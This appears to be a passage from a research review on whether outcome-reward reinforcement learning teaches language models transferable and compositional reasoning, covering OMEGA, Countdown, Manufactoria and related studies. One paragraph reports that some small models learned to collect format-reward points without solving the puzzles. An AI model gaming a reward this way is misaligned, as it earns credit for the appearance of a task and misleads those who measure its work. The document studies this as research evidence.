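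To look for such shifts, the researchers took 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before GRPO and 16 after, and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming task was to find where one pattern of text occurs near another. Before training, all 16 solutions compared every pair of positions. After training on mathematics alone, 11 of the 16 used binary search, a faster method, and better formatting can't explain that change of algorithm.

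The theory is hard to test as an explanation of transfer, however. Nobody has measured $S$ and $M$ for the benchmarks, so the formula can fit either a gain or a loss after the fact. The 240 questions also came only from mathematics, science and programming, not from the benchmarks where Qwen's scores fell most. One example of a loss doesn't seem to involve a change of strategy. On a ToolUse question about axolotls, the trained model made the correct request to an outside tool, as the starting model had. It then kept writing, wrote the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

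The best evidence of real transfer in the study comes from BoxNet, a planning task. In one problem, Gemma had to move three boxes to their targets, one of them through a neighbouring square. It failed in all 1,024 attempts before the mathematics training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. The researchers compared a plan from before the training with one from after, and both were in the right format, but the earlier plan delivered only one box. However, this single problem was chosen because Gemma's success rate on it changed so much, and its average success rate on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

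### A 52-point gain and a 5-point gain

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., October 2026) shows how easily format can inflate a transfer result. The researchers made false mathematical statements by removing a condition from a theorem, then trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples. For instance, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it with GRPO, using a program to check each counterexample.

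After this training, accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.65 on MATH-500 but only from 0.83 to 0.88 on GSM8K. Zouak and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the model learned a new, transferable skill. They gave every model the same prompt and didn't train on either benchmark's answer format.

The low starting score on MATH-500 suggests that most of that gain came instead from the model learning to present its answers in a form the grader could read. A model that solves 83% of GSM8K should solve far more than 13% of MATH-500, and the released Qwen3-4B solved most of the competition problems in the paraphrase test by Li, Zhu and colleagues. The starting model here probably solved many MATH-500 problems but gave answers the grader couldn't read. Using the same prompt before and after training doesn't prevent this, because training can change how a model responds to the prompt.

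On GSM8K, the starting model already formatted its answers properly, so the 5-point gain is a better guide to what the model learned. It may be an underestimate, since the model could gain at most 17 points. This limit explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks' gains, because training removed about 29% of the errors on GSM8K and 60% of those on MATH-500.

Zouak and colleagues report how many of the counterexample answers the checking program could read, so those results can be split like the boxed answers on MATH.

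| | Readable answers (%) | Right (%) | Right, as share of readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42 | 30 | 71 |
| After imitation | 82 | 35 | 43 |
| After GRPO, with partial credit | 94 | 50 | 53 |

The final model's readable answers were correct less often than the starting model's, perhaps because the starting model gave readable answers mainly to easy questions. The step from imitation to GRPO is easier to interpret because most answers were already readable. If accuracy on readable answers had stayed at 43%, the rise from 82% to 94% readable would have added about 5 points to overall accuracy. GRPO added 15, so roughly 10 points came from better counterexamples.

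### Interpreting gains and losses in other domains

A gain in another domain is good evidence against memorized training answers and shortcuts that work only in the training domain. To show that a skill carried over, researchers also have to rule out explanations based on format, response length and knowledge from pretraining. The checks used within one domain also help here: the best prompt for the starting model, a generous token limit, a count of readable answers, and control runs with random or format-only rewards. If the model trained with correct rewards still clearly outperforms the controls in the other domain across several training runs, then learning which answers were right in one domain must have helped in the other.

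A loss, or no change, in another domain is evidence against the claim that training improved the model's reasoning in general, but it doesn't show that the gain in the training domain was a proxy gain. Understanding in the working sense applies to a kind of problem, and a sound method for solving equations may not help with reading a table. The prompt's format can also cause a loss. After training to imitate counterexamples, Zouak and colleagues' model recognised none of 347 true theorems as true when the prompt had the same style as in training, but it recognised 21% when asked directly whether each was true or false. To find out whether a model has learned better mathematics, researchers need to test it on mathematics that its old methods don't cover.

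## Transfer to harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

A model can improve at a kind of problem by learning a procedure that works only on problems like those it was trained on. To find out how widely the procedure applies, researchers train a model on a narrow set of problems and test it on problems that differ in a known way. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three such differences, drawing on Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

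### Three kinds of generalization

*Exploratory generalization* means using a trained skill on a more complex problem. A model might practise counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then have to count them in a twelve-sided polygon.

*Compositional generalization* means combining skills that the model practised separately. For example, a model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.

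*Transformative generalization* means finding a new approach to a problem that looks familiar. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can split the count into cases by how often each letter appears, which gives 130. In the test, the model must find the number of words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for a general $n$. It is easier to start with all $3^n$ possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter $n$ times, which gives $3^n-3$. This is similar to a hard perturbation, except that the researchers also control what the model practised.

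### Reinforcement learning on OMEGA

OMEGA generates problems from 40 templates and sorts them by complexity. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each type of generalization. For exploratory generalization, they trained the model on the two easiest levels and tested it on harder ones. The table shows three of the results.

| Test | Change on the trained type (points) | Change beyond it (points) |
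|---|---|---|
| Harder logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder geometry problems | +31 | +8 |
| Matrix rank problems that call for a new approach | +56 | −30 |

Most of the gain on logic puzzles carried over to harder ones, but little did for highest common factors. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 only from 6% to 10%, and even training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%.

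The model rarely combined skills successfully. After training, it often scored above 69% on two skills tested separately, but its score on problems that needed both usually rose by a few points at most, and didn't rise at all on problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots. Some of these failures are unsurprising, because the model hadn't mastered every component skill. On pattern-matching problems, for instance, it improved from 6% to only 22%, so it could hardly do well on problems that also needed another skill.

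The trained model often scored 0% on the transformative problems. Its score rose by 10 points in one setting, but when Sun, Hu and colleagues read the solutions, they found the model still using the old method on variants simple enough for that method to work.

Difficulty may explain many of these zero scores. One training problem is the cubic equation $-36x^3+272x^2-412x-240=0$, whose solutions are 5, 3 and −4/9. A model can find them by trying the fractions that the coefficients allow. The matching test problem is $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$, which has no rational solutions. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns it into a quadratic equation in $t^5$ and gives $x=2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$. A student who understands cubics well could easily miss this substitution, so a model's failure to solve the problem is weak evidence of how flexibly it uses what it knows.

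The matrix-rank result is harder to explain in this way. The starting model already solved 70% of the test problems, so they weren't too hard for it, but the trained model solved only about 40%. The studies of hard perturbations didn't compare models before and after training like this. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because training strengthened a familiar method at the expense of alternatives. However, this is a single setting, and in most of the others the starting model solved too few problems to show a similar fall.

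### Programs for bouncing balls

Some of the same researchers found that models combined skills much better when the answer was a program. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a polygon and return their exact positions at a given time. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

The training covered six skills, with 1,000 problems for each. For example, the container rotated in some problems, and in others it moved or gravity acted on the object. For nearly 200 training steps the model received almost no reward, then its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. Researchers call such a sudden improvement after a long plateau *grokking*.

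The trained model also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills in ways it hadn't practised, such as a container that both moves and rotates. The starting model had solved almost none. On single-skill problems, the trained model solved 70% to 85% at the difficulty level used in training, 15% to 50% two levels up, and under 10% three levels up. It also scored near zero on motions with a special structure, such as an object that repeats the same path forever.

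Sun, Cao and colleagues explain the contrast with OMEGA by noting that parts of a program can be merged without a new idea. A program for a rotating container already recalculates the walls' positions at each moment, so making the container move as well adds one term to that calculation. Finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, however, requires seeing how two methods fit together.

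The training data may have contained bouncing-ball programs, since people had widely used them as an informal test of language models. The starting model's near-zero score on the combined problems partly controls for this prior exposure. But that model also solved few of the single-skill problems, so it may have been able to combine skills but unable to write an accurate simulator. The small difference between the trained model's scores on single-skill and combined problems is therefore better evidence of composition than the rise from near zero.

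### A language invented for the test

To control more strictly for prior exposure, Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a small programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Because the syntax was new, the model's training data could not have contained solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the model must build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours.

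The starting model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. If it made that many attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. After training, the model solved all of them. This is strong evidence against the view in the coverage dispute that outcome rewards only make a model's existing solutions more likely.

However, the model learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail rewards alone, because it made no successful attempts that could be reinforced. Sun, Cao and colleagues first had to reward it for the share of tests that each program passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. Even then, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps before it suddenly improved. Partial credit still depends only on what the finished program does, but it gives the model much more information than a single pass or fail.

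Partial credit didn't help on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a complete solution. An ordered series of easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if it included the right ones. The model mastered the target puzzles almost completely after practising matching colour patterns, but not after equally difficult practice on reading the colours as binary numbers. The Manufactoria experiment shows that a model can learn a procedure it almost never used before, given suitable intermediate steps. It didn't test whether the model could combine that procedure with others.

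### A pattern removed from training

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested combination more directly by removing one way of combining operations from the training problems. They used Countdown puzzles, which require reaching a target number using each given number once. For example, one way to reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 is $2\times2\times3+4$.

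Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, so $9/3+1$ has the pattern $A/B+C$. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers, but left out every puzzle generated from $A/B+C$ or from 14 related four-number patterns. One of the 14 is $(A+B)/C+D$, which becomes $A/B+C$ once the first two numbers are added.

Simple arithmetic is very common in the model's original training data, so Park and colleagues could not remove these patterns from it. They measured how often the model used each pattern correctly before and after the reinforcement learning, with 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle. The last column of the table is calculated from ten test puzzles per pattern.

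| Pattern left out of training | Correct uses before | Correct uses after | After, as share of attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A/B+C$ | 127 | 5,631 | 55 |
| $A/B+C/D$ | 24 | 7,159 | 70 |
| $A-B/C-D$ | 27 | 5,078 | 50 |
| $(A+B)/C+D$ | 27 | 294 | 3 |
| $(A/B+C)/D$ | 0 | 21 | 0.2 |
| All 14 four-number patterns | 386 | 25,303 | 18 |

The starting model wrote $A/B+C$ 1,335 times across all the test puzzles, but only 127 of these were correct uses on the puzzles meant for it. After training, it wrote the pattern 5,705 times, and 5,631 of these were correct uses on those puzzles. So the model could already write the pattern, and training taught it when the pattern gives the target. Park and colleagues leave open whether this counts as new reasoning or as bringing out an existing ability.

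The model used two of the longer patterns correctly in at least 60% of attempts but others almost never, so learning how to combine operations in general can't fully explain the results. Learning to search better may also have contributed. A model that tries many expressions in its reasoning trace and checks each one will sometimes find a pattern it hasn't practised. That is a useful general procedure, but it differs from recognising which operations a puzzle needs.

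Park and colleagues also discarded unstable training runs. The reward included 0.1 points for a properly formatted answer, and some of the smaller models learned to collect those points without solving the puzzles. All three runs of the 1.5B model trained only on three-number puzzles got stuck on this shortcut, while all three trained on a random half of all the patterns escaped it. The Countdown results are therefore evidence of what outcome rewards can teach, but not of how reliably they teach it.

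Some combinations are hard because of the order in which a model writes. To write $A/(B-C/D)$, it has to commit to dividing $A$ before it has written the divisor. In runs that included all the patterns, the 1.5B model's division patterns were correct 61% of the time when three of the four numbers came after the main division sign, 77% when three came before it, and 88% when there were two on each side. Park and colleagues then had a 3B model write every operation before its numbers, as in "div(add(1, 2), 3)", which requires planning ahead for both sides. Most of the difference between the two uneven splits disappeared.

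### When outcome rewards can teach a combination

A mathematical analysis explains why such training could succeed on one task and fail on another. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, consider a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and only has to choose one at each step. For skill $j$ at step $s$, they define the *task-advantage ratio*

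$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ chosen at step } s)}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{another skill chosen at step } s)}$$

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that training favours sound solutions when they succeed more often than unsound ones, but the rule here applies to each step separately.

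Suppose the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step, for some fixed $\alpha>0$, while every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right combination with high probability, in a number of updates that grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A task meets this condition if, for example, each wrong step independently halves the chance of a right answer. The right skill then doubles the chance at every step, however long the solution is.

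Other tasks give almost no credit for being partly right. In one, the model gets a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to multiply together a hidden subset of them. If it picks the wrong subset, its answer is still right half the time, and fixing one mistake doesn't help while others remain. For a model that starts by choosing at random, Barzilai and colleagues calculate an $\alpha$ of $1/2^{d-1}$, so the training time grows exponentially with the length of the list. With 20 numbers, $\alpha$ is about one in 500,000.

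The outcome can also depend on the quality of the starting model. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits. Writing 1 then 1 always earns the reward, while writing 2 then 2 earns it only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability 0.25 at each step. If it begins with 1, it succeeds 25% of the time, because it still has to write another 1. If it begins with 2, it succeeds when the prompt is 1 and the next digit is 2, which happens $0.5\times0.75=37.5\%$ of the time. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write 2, and accuracy settles at 50%. If the initial probability of writing 1 is above one third, training makes 1 more likely and accuracy approaches 100%.

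This makes it plausible that a weak starting model could get stuck with a method that works only some of the time, but the analysis is greatly simplified. It assumes that the skills never change and that training uses only successful attempts. Nobody has measured task-advantage ratios in the OMEGA or Countdown experiments, so we don't know whether these ratios explain the different results.

### Training on whole tasks or on their parts

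In OMEGA, the model practised skills separately and had to combine them only in the test. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training on the combined tasks. It used operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store data. In one task, the model must start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

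One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, with reward only for a correct final result. Both trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10. Length is the number of items for single operations and the number of operations for sequences. The tests went up to length 30.

Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and usually preserved or improved it on single operations. Training on single operations often improved accuracy on those but helped little or not at all on sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. These results don't show that a model can combine separately learned skills without practice, because the copy that did well on sequences had trained on them.

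Errors add up over a long sequence. A model that performs each operation correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a sequence of 30 operations correctly only $0.98^{30}\approx55\%$ of the time. Long sequences also produce intermediate lists that may be rare in single-operation training. Skill transfers more easily from whole sequences to single operations, because a model that completes whole sequences must usually get the first operation right.

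The copy trained on sequences also practised several operations per problem, which could explain part of its advantage. That difference can't easily explain the results on segment trees, where the model has to work on separate branches and then merge them. On these problems, the copy trained on single operations performed individual operations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

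This may help reconcile OMEGA with Countdown. The Countdown model had never trained on $A/B+C$, but it had trained on many other ways of combining operations, while the OMEGA model had trained only on separate skills. Outcome rewards may teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the training problems already require some combining. The bouncing-ball programs fit this explanation less well, since each training problem was meant to test one skill. But even a single-skill simulator has to track motion and handle collisions, so the model still got training in combining parts of a program.

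### A sound method that disappears on harder problems

A model may learn a sound method and still not use it when a problem gets harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied this with functions that turn one string of digits into another. The model sees a function's code and an output, and must find inputs that produce that output.

To take an invented example, suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 312. A model can work backwards: the first input digit must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 2 or 7. Pang and Wang call this approach *derivation*. With *enumeration*, the model guesses whole strings and checks each one. There are 1,000 strings of three digits but 10 billion of ten, so enumeration quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer.

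They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions for which several inputs can give the same output. Each problem gave an output of four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs that produce it. On six new functions with problems of the same size, the model was right about 90% of the time, and a language-model judge found that 85% of its solutions used derivation. Recall can't explain this result, and anyone auditing the reasoning would have found a good method.

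The researchers then made the problems harder by asking for more inputs, using longer outputs, doing both, or using functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model was asked for three to six inputs. On the other three sets, the model used derivation in fewer than half of its solutions, and its accuracy fell to 6% with the length-changing functions. In most failures, the model guessed string after string until it reached its token limit.

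Pang and Wang trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with only one possible answer. On the harder sets, this copy used derivation almost twice as often as the other copy and was much more accurate, although their accuracy on the ordinary problems was about the same. They argue that one-answer problems encourage derivation because each step leaves less uncertainty. Training on such problems is an unexpected way to improve performance on problems with several answers. Testing the two copies only on the ordinary problems would not have revealed how differently they would do on harder ones, even if their solutions had been examined as well as their accuracy.

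It's less clear that a preference for derivation caused the improvement. The one-answer problems may have made the model better at working backwards through a function, so it had less need to guess. The judge also counted everything except pure guessing as derivation, which could include poor attempts to derive the answer. Either way, the result shows that adding a different type of problem can change how far a method transfers, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

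OMEGA reports a similar pattern in a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. As the matrices in rank problems grew, the share of reasoning in the model's wrong solutions that went to calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, while the share that went to guesses about the answer rose. The calculations it did do were more often correct on the larger matrices, so arithmetic mistakes alone don't explain its lower accuracy.

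### Generated tasks and natural problems

All the main training experiments above used generated problems. A generator can produce new test problems that the model can't have memorized. It also lets researchers control which skills the model practises and change one feature at a time, such as the number of steps or how they combine. Public mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, mix topics and difficulty levels, so it is hard to tell which skill produced a gain or whether a test problem requires a new combination.

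Generating problems doesn't automatically provide this control. Park and colleagues examined 10,000 puzzles from an existing Countdown dataset and found that 18 of the 114 possible patterns were missing and that simple ones dominated. A model trained on that dataset seemed to improve steadily, but it did not reliably learn most four-number patterns. It ended up performing much worse than a model trained on Park and colleagues' own puzzles, which covered the patterns much more evenly.

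Solving new problems also doesn't prove that a model learned new skills, because apart from the invented Manufactoria language, these tasks use arithmetic, algebra and programming that were probably in the models' pretraining data. Testing a model before reward training shows how well it could already do the task, but not which parts of the task it had already learned.

It is also uncertain how these results apply to natural problems. A Countdown solution divides into operations, but a proof or a scientific explanation has no agreed list of skills, and people may disagree about whether it needed a new approach. Success at combining skills also varied between tasks, from almost none in most OMEGA settings to 60% or 70% accuracy on combined bouncing-ball problems, so no single result can serve as an estimate for natural problems. The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion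 parameters, and larger ones may combine skills more easily.

Two pilot studies used more natural tasks. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to turn users' requests into calls to outside tools. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. Park et al. studied formal proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B that split into two parts. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35% of the examples the model had learned to imitate, but only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The drop fits their finding that such structures are harder to learn, but it may have happened before reinforcement learning, since the version of the model from just before that stage wasn't available for comparison.

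The strongest models of 2026 solve new problems that seem to require combining ideas. Claude Fable 5, for example, solved all six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures of small models on OMEGA therefore don't show that language models in general can't do this. But outsiders don't know which problems Claude Fable 5 trained on, so they can't tell which combinations were new to it or whether outcome rewards taught it to make them.
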